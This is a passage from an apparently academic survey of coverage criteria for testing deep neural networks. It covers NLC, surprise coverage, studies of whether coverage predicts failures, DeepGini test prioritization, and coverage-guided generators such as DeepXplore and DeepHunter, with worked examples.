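*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports two practical problems with surprise coverage. The distance version compares each test input with every training trace, and it took more than 12 hours to assess one suite on ImageNet, which has about a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The likelihood version gave Carlini-Wagner images zero coverage on three CIFAR-10 networks, apparently because some calculations produced infinite values. This can happen when an output is far from the training values. In the one-neuron example above, a computer rounds the density at an output of 50 to zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

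Yuan and colleagues also object to treating neurons separately. They take the layer as the basic unit because its neurons process features jointly. To illustrate this, they trained three networks on MNIST that shared the same two-neuron layer but did different jobs: generating images, generating images of a requested digit, and classifying images. Plotting the two neurons' outputs against each other produced differently shaped clouds of points, even where the range of outputs was the same. Criteria that record only ranges or distances could hardly distinguish such networks.

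From such considerations they derive eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

| Requirement | How Yuan and colleagues try to meet it |
|---|---|
| Describe continuous outputs precisely | Use the variance of each neuron's outputs, with no thresholds |
| Capture correlations between neurons | Use the covariance of every pair of neurons in a layer |
| Reflect how a layer's outputs are distributed | Collect these values in a matrix that describes the shape of the cloud |
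| Respond to changes in density | Let outliers and new clusters change the matrix |
| Be able to use training data | Allow the matrix to start from the training data |
| Run as matrix operations | Compute the matrix with standard deep-learning software |
| Update cheaply | Add new inputs without going back over old ones |
| Need no hyperparameters | Leave the tester no threshold, bin width or layer to choose |

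NLC's designers rated twelve earlier criteria against their list of eight requirements, and none met them all. By their own assessment NLC meets all eight, as they designed it to. The list omits the properties that make code coverage usable as a measure of progress: it never falls when tests are added, it doesn't depend on their order, and it has a known maximum.

The calculation starts with the covariance of each pair of neurons,

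$$\varsigma_{i,j}=\mathbb{E}\big[(n_i-\mathbb{E}[n_i])(n_j-\mathbb{E}[n_j])\big]$$

where $n_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and the averages run over the test suite. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, these values form an $m_l\times m_l$ covariance matrix. NLC adds up their absolute values, divides by the number of entries, and sums over the layers:

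$$NLC=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}|\varsigma_{i,j}|$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the two inputs in a suite produce the outputs (0, 0) and (2, 4). The means are 1 and 2, the variances are 1 and 4, and the covariance is 2. The covariance appears twice in the matrix, so the layer's score is $(1+4+2+2)/4=2.25$.

A high score means the outputs vary a lot, together or separately. Because variance can fall when a new input lands near the average, Yuan and colleagues update the score only when it increases. They regard a score that has stopped rising as a sign that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. The method is fast. On ResNet-50, NLC took 4.4 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage and 432.5 seconds for distance-based surprise coverage.

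### Reported results for NLC

Yuan and colleagues first asked whether NLC measures diversity. They compared the ordinary test images with suites made by adding random noise to just 100 of them. They reasoned that the real images were the most diverse, followed by the larger noisy suite and then the smaller one. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the suites added the following to what the training data had already covered:

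| Criterion | 10,000 test images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, 100 sections | 8.5% | 28.4% | 27.0% |
| Top-10 patterns | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Likelihood surprise coverage, bins | 196 | 628 | 423 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC gave the expected order, and it did so on all three image classifiers tested, with both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on a text classifier. Most earlier criteria gave the 100,000 noisy copies the highest score. Yuan and colleagues conclude that these criteria respond more to the number of inputs than to their diversity. Surprise coverage often scored even the 10,000 noisy copies above the real images, which they attribute to the fact that it measures how much an input differs from the training data.

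The next experiment compared ordinary test images with successful adversarial attacks. On ResNet-50, NLC rose by 1.0 for the test images, 2.4 for Carlini-Wagner images and 22.9 for PGD images. The adversarial suites were about five times as large because they were made from the training images, but PGD images made from the test set still raised NLC by 8.6. Neuron coverage increased most for the ordinary test images.

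NBC and SNAC, which count outputs outside the training range, were also higher for adversarial images. Yuan and colleagues tested whether this was due to the failures or just the added noise by altering 1,000 test images without changing the network's answers. On ResNet-50 with Carlini-Wagner noise, NBC rose by 3.3%, although it had not risen for the full set of 10,000 test images. NLC rose by only 0.13. This is good evidence that the noise itself raises NBC, but it is less informative about NLC, which might be lower for any suite of 1,000 images than for one of 10,000. The same 1,000 images without noise would have been a better comparison.

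The last experiment used coverage to guide a search for failures. A program repeatedly changed images, for example by rotating, blurring or restyling them, and kept a changed image only if it stayed within set limits and raised coverage. Each run ended after 10,000 rounds or six hours. When NLC guided the search, ResNet-50 misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 resulting images on CIFAR-10, compared with 4,730 from random changes. On ImageNet the figures were 9,975 and 6,448. The images guided by NLC also scored as more natural on two standard automatic measures, and the errors on ImageNet were spread over 732 classes rather than 595.

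However, the comparison with random changes was uneven. The random program accepted the first change it tried and did not check the limits, while the guided one could try up to 50 changes per round. A random search with the same checks would show how much of the advantage comes from NLC. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on more than 98% of images against the CIFAR-10 networks, so producing many failures does not require NLC. NLC may still help find different failures, since rotation and blurring change images in ways that these attacks do not.

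### Order and the missing maximum

Kim and colleagues argue in a 2026 critique that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion. Two of the five critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had proposed surprise adequacy, but most of the critique's objections can be checked with simple arithmetic.

Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron. The mean is 0 and the variance is $(100+100)/2=100$. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to $(100+100+25+25)/4=62.5$. The score drops by more than a third even though the larger suite contains both original tests and the two extra tests might be interesting boundary cases.

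Counting only tests that raise the score prevents the drop but makes the result depend on the order of the four tests. If the tests with outputs of ±10 come first, the score is 100 and the program leaves out the ±5 tests. If the ±5 tests come first, the score rises from 0 to 25, and the ±10 tests then raise it to 62.5.

Kim and colleagues checked whether this matters in practice by shuffling the test images 20 times for each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was 7.46% to 10.42%. Differences of this size would not reverse comparisons like those in the diversity experiment, where the real images scored at least twice as high as the noisy ones, but they would make it hard for a developer to tell whether 50 new tests have added anything.

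NLC also has no upper limit, so it cannot be expressed as a percentage of testing completed. Yuan and colleagues accept this, arguing that network coverage is not simply analogous to code coverage and that reaching a maximum would mean little, since training images alone can bring neuron coverage to 100%. They advise raising NLC as high as possible and say that no general rule can determine how many inputs this takes.

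Kim and colleagues reply that this doesn't tell a developer when to stop. But they think NLC could be useful for guiding automatic test generators, which only have to identify inputs that raise the score. They also say the experiment on guided search was properly designed.

Surprise is unbounded too, which is why Kim, Feldt and Yoo sorted it into bins. Binning restores a maximum but also brings back the hand-picked settings that Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid. Kim and colleagues suggest that a measure of volume might be continuous and still never fall as tests are added. For one neuron, the simplest version would be the distance between its lowest and highest outputs. In the example, this is 20 for the ±10 tests and stays at 20 when the ±5 tests join them, in any order. This distance still has no maximum, and it ignores gaps within the range.

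### What a single score leaves out

A covariance matrix describes which neurons vary together, but most of this information disappears when NLC adds up the entries. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two patterns that three neurons might show:

| Pattern | Variance of each neuron | Covariance of neurons 1 and 2 | Covariance of neurons 2 and 3 | Covariance of neurons 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
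| Chain | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pair | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 2 is correlated with both other neurons in the chain, whereas in the pair only neurons 1 and 3 are correlated. Each covariance appears twice in the matrix, so the absolute values sum to $12+4=16$ in both cases and NLC is the same. Kim and colleagues also object to the double counting because it gives covariances too much weight relative to variances.

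Taking absolute values also discards the direction of a correlation. In the earlier two-neuron example, the outputs (0, 4) and (2, 0) would score 2.25, the same as (0, 0) and (2, 4), although one neuron's output now falls as the other's rises. Yuan and colleagues criticised older criteria for staying the same when one digit's cloud of activations is rotated by 90 degrees. NLC also stays the same when a single cloud of two neurons' outputs is rotated this way, because the rotation only swaps the two variances and reverses the sign of the covariance.

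Kim and colleagues propose replacing the sum with the determinant, which is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues and reflects the volume of the cloud. The determinant is 56 for the chain and 48 for the pair, so it distinguishes them. They prefer it to two options that need less computation, the sum of the variances, which ignores correlations, and the largest eigenvalue, which describes the spread in only one direction.

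They acknowledge that the determinant takes longer to compute and does not solve the problems with order and the missing maximum. It also has another serious weakness, because it is zero whenever one neuron's output never changes or the layer has at least as many neurons as the suite has inputs. In the two-input example it is $1\times4-2\times2=0$. A suite of 500 images would therefore score zero on any layer with 500 or more neurons, however varied the images were.

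Adding up the layers causes a different problem, because variance grows with the square of the outputs. A layer with outputs ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, other things being equal. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total score for every network and image collection they tested. Yuan and colleagues meant to combine information from all layers, although the last layer's dominance could be defended because deeper layers represent more abstract features and testers often choose the deepest layer anyway. Kim and colleagues recommend a separate score for each layer, but one suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, leaving no overall winner.

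Causality-aware coverage tries to track the causal relations between neurons. Two neurons can vary together because one influences the other or because both respond to a third, and covariance alone cannot separate these cases. *CC: Causality-Aware Coverage Criterion for Deep Neural Networks* (Ji et al., 2023) therefore scores a test suite by the new causal relations it provides for testing. According to Guo and colleagues, the method uses the network's activity to infer a graph of which neurons affect which, then compares it with a reference graph to see which links the tests can refute.

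Ji and colleagues report that their criterion outperforms earlier ones on ordinary images, adversarial images and images with a hidden trigger planted by an attacker, with moderate overhead. The score is a percentage, but it depends on the quality of the inferred graph. They note that standard causal inference faces theoretical and practical obstacles in neural networks, and they try to overcome these with shortcuts specific to such networks.

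### The disputed ranking of test suites

Much of the evidence for NLC depends on rankings that Yuan and colleagues fixed in advance. They assumed that real images should score above noisy copies, that successful attacks should score above ordinary test images, and that 1,000 altered but correctly handled images should score below the full test set. They needed a standard like this because nobody knows how much of a network's behaviour a test suite covers. Kim and colleagues object that ranking suites this way conflates coverage with diversity or the ability to reveal failures.

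They also question whether noisy copies produce less diverse activations. They compared the average distribution of activations for the CIFAR-10 test set with that for noisy copies of 100 images, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The difference was 0.00006 when they picked the 100 images at random. It was 0.011, almost 200 times as large, when all 100 came from one cluster of similar images.

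This shows that the choice of the 100 images matters, but it is weak evidence that the copies are as diverse as the full set. A random sample of 100 people can have the same average height and income as a whole country without containing as many different people. It still seems reasonable to expect, as Yuan and colleagues do, that 10,000 real photographs are more varied than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 of them, at least if diversity refers to what the images show.

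The objection to the ranking of altered images is stronger in principle. Even when adversarial noise does not change the network's answer, it can push an image closer to the point where the answer would change, and such images may reveal faults that ordinary ones miss. Kim and colleagues tested this on 101 deliberately damaged versions of a CIFAR-10 network. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them and the altered images 46, a small difference. Kim and colleagues also appear to have altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered only 1,000 images and based their ranking partly on the smaller size of that set.

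Kim and colleagues suggest building a sequence of suites in which each contains all the tests of the one before. Each suite is then guaranteed to be at least as strong as the previous one, and researchers can measure how sensitively a criterion responds at each step. This method does not work for NLC in its present form, because NLC can fall when tests are added or, with the correction, depend on their order. Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

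## Whether coverage predicts failures

Under most criteria, adding inputs to a test suite never lowers its coverage, so larger suites usually score higher, whatever they contain. Suppose one image in 5,000 pushes a neuron into a rarely used part of its range. A random suite of 5,000 images has about a 63% chance of containing such an image, and a suite of 10,000 has about an 86% chance. The larger suite is more likely to cover that part of the range, even if the network fails on none of the extra images.

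This confound affects much of the early evidence. Ma and colleagues, for example, doubled the size of the suite when they added adversarial images to test their criteria. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, ran the missing control on ResNet-20, an image classifier. They took 5,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and added either the other 5,000 or 5,000 images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack. They then measured KMNC, the share of sections of the neurons' normal ranges that a suite reaches:

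| Suite | KMNC |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| With 5,000 more ordinary images | 64.50% |
| With 5,000 adversarial images instead | 63.83% |

The adversarial images raised coverage by 5.3 percentage points, but the ordinary images used as a control raised it slightly more. The increase from the adversarial images is therefore not evidence that coverage responds to failures.

### Suites of equal size

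In their main study, Chen and colleagues compared only suites of the same size. They used nine combinations of dataset and network: LeNet-5 on MNIST, two networks on CIFAR-10, one on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), two on ImageNet, two steering networks and a speech recogniser. For each combination, they made as many adversarial inputs as there were test inputs, using up to four attacks. They then drew 500 random suites for each attack and each suite size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs). The share of adversarial inputs in a suite could be anything from none to all.

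If coverage tracks failures, suites with more adversarial inputs should score higher. Chen and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if coverage always rises with the adversarial share, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend. They called a correlation moderate from 0.4 upwards. These are the results for suites of 1,000, across 29 combinations of network and attack:

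| Criterion | Combinations at 0.4 or above | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0 of 29 | −0.86 | 0.34 |
| KMNC | 1 of 29 | −0.99 | 0.58 |
| Top-3 coverage | 2 of 29 | −0.98 | 0.53 |
| NBC | 3 of 29 | −0.67 | 0.79 |
| SNAC | 5 of 29 | −0.65 | 0.81 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 5 of 25 | −0.74 | 0.78 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 13 of 29 | −0.25 | 0.99 |

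The distance version does not apply to the steering networks. The smaller suites gave similar results. Some adversarial inputs don't make the network fail, but the conclusions stayed the same when Chen and colleagues used the share of inputs that the network got wrong.

Criteria that count activations predicted failures poorly, and in many cases coverage fell as the share of adversarial inputs rose. Chen and colleagues attribute this to adversarial inputs being spread across much the same regions as ordinary ones, so that they reach few new neurons or sections. Sign-sign coverage, the criterion modelled on aviation software, was too computationally demanding for the full study. In a smaller experiment on VGG-16, using 200 test suites and images generated by the Carlini-Wagner attack, its correlation was −0.54.

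SNAC, which counts neurons pushed above their training maximum, was the best of the activation counts, but its success depended on the attack. On ResNet-20 its correlation was 0.72 with the one-step gradient attack and at most 0.14 with the other three. The one-step attack does not minimise the change to an image, so its images lie further from ordinary ones and are more likely to push neurons out of range. An evaluation that used only this attack would greatly overrate SNAC.

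### Where surprise coverage worked

The likelihood version of surprise coverage reached 0.4 on five of the nine pairs: LeNet-5, ResNet-20, both steering networks and the speech recogniser. These five pairs account for fewer than half of the combinations, because the other four networks were all image classifiers tested with four attacks each.

Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into bins and measures the share that a test suite fills. It can rise with the share of adversarial inputs in the suite when those inputs spread over bins that ordinary inputs rarely reach. On VGG-16, many adversarial inputs were more surprising than ordinary ones, but their values were so close together that they filled only a few bins. On one of the ImageNet networks, adversarial and ordinary images had similar surprise values. Chen and colleagues attribute this to low accuracy, because the method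 compares an input with training data from the class the network predicts, and that prediction is often wrong on ImageNet.

The result also depends on where the bins end. Chen and colleagues first set the upper bound at the highest surprise value of any test input, so that every input counted. They then lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth. The correlation fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08 on LeNet-5, and from between 0.54 and 0.71 to below −0.8 on ResNet-20. They call this change relatively slight, but it may not be, since the most surprising tenth probably consists largely of adversarial inputs, which the criterion is meant to detect. But the bound exists to exclude irrelevant inputs, and testers have no rule for where to put it.

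### Suites of ordinary inputs

Adding adversarial inputs to test suites makes it easy to vary the number of failures, but testers often work with ordinary data. Chen and colleagues also drew 500 suites of each size from the ordinary test inputs alone. Of 61 combinations of network and criterion, 45 showed no significant correlation between coverage and the share of failures, 13 showed a weak positive correlation and 3 showed a negative one. No correlation reached 0.4, even for surprise coverage.

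Chen and colleagues point out that many of the networks make few errors on ordinary inputs, so the share of failures hardly differs between suites. Random sampling keeps the share similar even when errors are common. VGG-19 misclassifies about 35% of the ImageNet test images, and nearly all random suites of 1,000 would contain between 32% and 38% failures. This leaves little variation for any criterion to predict, so the test can't show that coverage is unrelated to natural failures. It does suggest that a tester with several random suites of the same size would gain almost nothing by picking the one with the highest coverage.

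An earlier, smaller study, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li and colleagues, 2019), came to a similar conclusion. According to Guo and colleagues, it used two datasets and found no significant correlation between coverage of neuron outputs and misclassification of natural inputs. Li and colleagues argued that high-coverage suites in earlier work had found many failures mainly because their inputs came from a search for adversarial examples.

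### The revised version

The same group later revised its paper, reached more favourable conclusions, and retitled it *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2024). (Ming Yan and Junjie Chen, who worked on both versions, are not the Yan and Chen whose studies of model quality and of ordinary software were mentioned earlier.) The new version covers eight criteria and ten pairs of dataset and network. Each test suite has 800 inputs, up to 70% of which are failures, and suites for classifiers contain every class.

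Activation counts again mostly failed to track failures. Surprise coverage did much better than before, and the likelihood version reached 0.4 in 27 of 30 combinations. Six pairs of dataset and network type appear in both versions, and four of them are image classifiers. For these four, with Carlini-Wagner images, the correlations between coverage and the share of failures changed as follows:

| Network and data | KMNC, first → revised | Likelihood surprise, first → revised | Distance surprise, first → revised |
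|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.27 → −0.94 | 0.91 → 0.97 | 0.46 → 0.98 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 → −0.95 | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.09 → 0.92 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.49 → −0.75 | 0.68 → 0.87 | −0.34 → 0.36 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.26 → −0.51 | −0.16 → 0.51 | −0.75 → −0.49 |

Yan and colleagues attribute the negative figures for KMNC to failures concentrating in the sections near the ends of each neuron's range, so that a suite with more failures reaches fewer sections overall. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the correlation on LeNet-5 was positive in the first version. The trained networks, the way of composing suites and some of the code all changed between the two versions, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The correlation for the same criterion went from 0.27 to −0.94 on the same type of network and the same dataset, so it evidently depends a lot on how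 researchers build the suites.

The revised version also leaves out both ImageNet networks, on which surprise coverage had failed, and the test with ordinary inputs alone. The improvement from 13 of 29 combinations to 27 of 30 is therefore partly due to an easier set of tasks. Surprise coverage also improved on the four image classifiers used in both versions, so the easier tasks don't explain all of the improvement. But on the steering network used in both versions, the correlation for likelihood-based surprise coverage fell between versions, from 0.97 to 0.49 for partly blocked images and from 0.95 to 0.87 for images with changed lighting.

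### Coverage and the variety of classes

Yan and colleagues also tested whether coverage reflects diversity. They held the suite at 800 inputs, half of them failures, and varied the number of classes it included from a tenth of the total to all of them. Neuron coverage rose with the number of classes on all six image classifiers, with correlations between 0.65 and 1.00, and top-*k* coverage correlated about as strongly. NBC, SNAC and surprise coverage showed no consistent relation. These correlations look stronger than they would for individual suites, because Yan and colleagues computed them from the median coverage at each of ten levels, which removes the scatter between suites. But because they controlled for size, this is better evidence than that of Sun and colleagues, whose suite grew with each digit they added.

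Neuron coverage therefore seems to measure how many kinds of input a suite contains. This helps explain why it doesn't track errors in a mixed suite. When LeNet-5 misclassifies a 0 as a 6, the image probably activates many of the same neurons as real 6s, so it adds little or no coverage to a suite that already contains 6s.

If the suite contains only 0s, the same failure should add coverage, and Yan and colleagues found that it does. On LeNet-5, the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of failures was 0.72 to 0.85 for suites with a single digit and −0.05 to 0.22 for suites with all ten. The correlation weakened steadily as they added digits.

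They conclude that activation counts are useful for generating failures when the seed inputs come from only a few classes. This may be right, but the use is narrow. A tester who knows that every image in a suite shows a 0 doesn't need coverage to recognise failures, since any other answer is wrong. For generating failures, the number of different classes the network predicts would be a simpler signal, and comparing activation counts with that baseline would show whether they add any information.

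### Robustness and other measures of quality

Some researchers have asked whether coverage predicts the quality of the network rather than the number of failures in a suite. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10, ranging from LeNet-1 to ResNet-101. They retrained each one three times, with images from a different attack each time, which gave 100 networks. They measured robustness mainly by the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an attacker must alter an input before the network's answer can change.

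Neuron coverage was slightly lower on more robust networks, with rank correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. On MNIST, no other criterion had a significant correlation with robustness. On CIFAR-10, the only positive one was a weak correlation between SNAC and the CLEVER score.

This finding is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because Dong and colleagues compared different networks on the same test images, whereas a tester wants to compare test suites for one network. The differences in coverage between LeNet-1 and ResNet-101 may simply reflect their architectures.

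Their retraining experiment is closer to the practical question. They measured how much the adversarial images raised coverage of the test set and how much more robust the network became after training on images from the same attack. If coverage were a good guide to useful training data, the two increases should be correlated. They found no correlation for any criterion, except that larger gains in top-*k* coverage went with smaller gains in the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. However, they kept only the successful adversarial images, and success rates ranged from 25% to 94% depending on the attack and the type of network. The number of added images presumably varied too, so suite size may again confound the results.

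Guo and colleagues summarise two more recent studies that examine a wider range of failures. In *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*, Zhiyu Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguished natural errors on familiar kinds of image from images outside the network's training distribution. Surprise coverage was more informative about natural errors than activation counts were. Much like Yan and colleagues, they also found that the earlier criteria did not reliably respond to both errors and diversity.

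In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Neuron Coverage Metrics*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed inputs in ways that should affect the output according to a known rule, and counted how often the network broke the rule. This required no human labels. Some coverage criteria correlated with the rate of violations, but the correlation was not consistent across suite sizes, rules and datasets. The method is a useful check because it does not depend on adversarial attacks, and its results showed the same kind of instability as those in the two versions of Chen and colleagues' paper.

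### Choosing which inputs to label

Coverage could still help with the more modest job of choosing which inputs to label. A company with a million unlabelled photographs may have enough money to label only a thousand. It would like to label those on which its network fails, either to learn about the network's weaknesses or to retrain it. A coverage-based method can first pick the photograph that covers the most, then repeatedly pick the one that adds the most coverage.

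The standard competitor is DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020. It ignores the hidden layers and uses only the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_C$ that the network assigns to the $C$ classes:

$$G(x)=1-\sum_{i=1}^{C}p_i^2$$

The score is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the network's probabilities would differ, so it is high when the network is unsure. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.5 each, the score is $1-(0.25+0.25)=0.5$. With 0.9 and 0.1, it is $1-(0.81+0.01)=0.18$. The tester labels the inputs with the highest scores first.

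DeepGini works well if the network's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the network is right 90% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 0.9, and half the time when it gives 0.5. Labelling ten images with a probability of 0.5 then reveals five failures on average, compared with one for ten images at 0.9. Coverage has no such direct link to failure. The first ordinary picture of a horse in a test suite may add a lot of coverage even though the network classifies it easily.

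Most comparisons favour uncertainty over coverage. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compared DeepGini, an uncertainty-based method, with coverage-based methods on running time, how early failures appeared in the ranking and how much retraining helped. Guo and colleagues report that DeepGini did better overall. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Wei Ma and colleagues, 2021) found moderate to strong correlations between uncertainty and misclassification. Selecting retraining data by uncertainty also improved accuracy more than selecting it by coverage.

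Zhiyu Wang and colleagues got a different result. They ranked inputs by how much coverage each one added and scored the ranking with the average percentage of fault detection (APFD). For $n$ inputs with $k$ failures at positions $o_1,\dots,o_k$ in the ranking,

$$APFD=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}o_i}{kn}+\frac{1}{2n}$$

An ordering of ten inputs with two failures scores 0.9 if the failures come first and 0.1 if they come last. A random order scores 0.5 on average. On natural errors, distance-based surprise coverage ranked inputs better than activation counts or uncertainty scores.

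Weiss and Tonella also used APFD, so the choice of measure does not explain the disagreement. Differences in datasets, networks or settings might explain it, because surprise coverage depends heavily on its upper bound. For now, Wang and colleagues' result justifies keeping surprise coverage in future comparisons, but it does not outweigh the evidence for uncertainty measures. DeepGini is also much easier to use, because it needs no training data and has no bins or layers to choose.

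A more recent comparison adds little. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) trained a small network to imitate the one under test, made many slightly damaged copies of the imitation, and prioritized adversarial inputs for which the damage often changed the answer. The method's advantage is that it needs only the tested network's answers, whereas DeepGini also needs its probabilities. They compared it with DeepGini, coverage, surprise and random selection on two datasets, and scored each method by the number of failures in the subset it selected, divided by the most that subset could have contained.

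Rahman and Eisty describe their method as consistently better than the alternatives, but it beat DeepGini in only 14 of 24 comparisons. DeepGini beat random selection in 16, neuron boundary coverage did so in 7, and distance-based surprise did so in one. Two of the reported figures exceed 1, the highest possible value. In one comparison, about 42% of the inputs were failures and random selection scored 0.87, which should happen only if the subset contained about 87% of all inputs. A subset that large can't miss much more than 30% of the failures, yet the surprise method scored 0.39. The new method ordered the inputs within its subsets about as well as chance, with APFD values close to 0.5 in every comparison. It would be unwise to rely on this study for or against any of the methods.

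### Errors the network is sure about

DeepGini cannot distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers. If a network gives its answer a probability of 0.98 and one other class 0.02, the score is 0.04 whether the answer is right or wrong. DeepGini therefore ranks a confident error at the bottom of the list, with thousands of easy, correctly classified inputs, and a tester with a limited budget will not label it.

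Such errors are easy to produce. The maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. DeepGini gives an image with that confidence a score of about 0.05, well below the 0.18 it gives a correctly classified image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. DeepGini should do better against an attack that stops as soon as the answer changes, since the network is then likely to give two classes similar probabilities.

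Replacing DeepGini with another uncertainty score that testers use, such as entropy or one minus the highest probability, does not help much. With two classes, all three scores rank inputs in the same order, because each depends only on how far the higher probability is above 0.5. With more classes, the rankings can differ, but an input with nearly all its probability on one class still ranks near the bottom.

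Faults in the training data can cause confident errors without any attacker. Training pushes a network to give a high probability to each image's label, even if the label is wrong. If the people who labelled MNIST had called every 9 with a straight stem a 1, a network trained on those labels would probably classify such 9s as 1s with high confidence. Surprise adequacy would also fail to flag these errors, because a new straight-stemmed 9 would closely resemble training images that the network classifies as 1s. Surprise adequacy is more promising for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data but still get a confident answer.

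DeepGini also scores each input separately. If a camera takes fifty nearly identical pictures of the same confusing road sign, all fifty go to the top of the list, and labelling them mostly reveals the same fault. A coverage-based method gives little or no credit for any picture after the first. Testers might do best to rank inputs by uncertainty and use coverage, or some simpler measure of similarity, to remove near-duplicates.

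Neither method gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, since a list designed to find failures will contain too many of them. According to Guo and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that even methods designed to shrink a suite while preserving its accuracy overlooked some classes and gave worse accuracy estimates as a result. It makes sense to use part of the labelling budget for a random sample, which gives an unbiased estimate and contains confident errors about as often as they occur in the data.

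## Generating inputs to raise coverage

Many coverage tools make new inputs instead of ranking existing ones. A generator starts from seed inputs that the network handles correctly, alters them, and saves the versions on which the network fails. To raise coverage, some tools use gradients to change an image so that chosen neurons become more active, while others alter images at random and keep the ones that increase coverage.

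### DeepXplore's joint objective

DeepXplore is the generator that Pei and colleagues introduced together with neuron coverage. It takes several networks trained for the same task and a set of unlabelled seeds, and it uses a seed only if all the networks agree on its class, $c$. It then picks one network at random, $F_j$, and tries to make it disagree with the others while activating a neuron that no test has activated yet. The quantity to increase is

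$$\text{obj}(x)=\sum_{i\neq j}F_i(x)[c]-\lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_i(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to class $c$, $f_n(x)$ is the output of the inactive neuron, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the goals. Suppose three networks are shown an image of a 7 and classify it as a 7 with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The third network is the one to fool, the inactive neuron has an output of 0.1, and both weights are 1, so the objective is $0.95+0.90-0.92+0.1=1.03$. If a change to the image lowers the third network's probability to 0.30 and raises the neuron's output to 0.4, while the other two probabilities stay the same, the objective rises to 1.95.

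The tool computes how the objective changes with each pixel and adjusts the image to raise the objective, much as PGD does with the loss. It allows only certain kinds of change, such as making the whole picture lighter or darker or covering part of it with a black rectangle. Once the chosen network disagrees with the others, the tool saves the image as a test and moves on to another seed. It stops when neuron coverage reaches a level the tester has set.

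Pei and colleagues report that DeepXplore found thousands of errors in their fifteen networks, taking less than a second per error on average on an ordinary laptop. But the first two terms of the objective already reward disagreement, so this success doesn't show that the coverage term helps. Their evidence for the coverage term is that it made the generated images differ more from one another, pixel by pixel. Pixel difference is a crude measure of variety, because moving a digit slightly to the left changes many pixels without changing anything of interest.

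### Fuzzing with DeepHunter and TensorFuzz

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of altered inputs and watching for failures. DeepHunter applies the idea to neural networks and needs no gradients. Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe its main loop, which starts from one network and a queue of correctly classified seed images:

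1. Pick a seed from the queue, preferably one that the tool has not picked often.
2. Alter its contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or else shift, scale, shear or rotate it.
3. Run the network on the altered image. If the answer differs from the answer for the seed, save the image as a failure.
4. Otherwise, measure coverage. If the image covers something new, add it to the queue. If not, discard it.

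The loop ends after a set number of rounds. It outputs the failures and the queue of images the network handled correctly, which developers can run again after updating the network. As its oracle, DeepHunter relies on the assumption that none of the alterations changes the correct label. To keep this plausible, it shifts, scales, shears or rotates an image at most once, because doing so repeatedly tends to produce invalid images.

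TensorFuzz, by Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow, uses a similar loop but defines coverage differently. It counts an input as new if its activations are far enough from those of the nearest earlier input. Odena and Goodfellow used the tool to find inputs that caused numerical errors and inputs on which a network disagreed with a lower-precision copy of itself.

Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on LeNet-4, a small digit classifier, for 2,000 rounds from 500 seeds:

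| Criterion that guided the search | Failures found |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2,096 |
| Top-*k* coverage | 2,032 |
| SNAC | 1,858 |
| NBC | 1,743 |
| KMNC | 1,124 |
| None | 390 |

The guided searches found roughly three to five times as many failures as the unguided one, which is good evidence for coverage guidance as DeepHunter implements it. However, guidance also determines which images go back into the queue, where they can accumulate changes over several rounds. Comparing the guided searches with one that returns the same number of images to the queue at random would separate the effect of coverage from the effect of larger changes.

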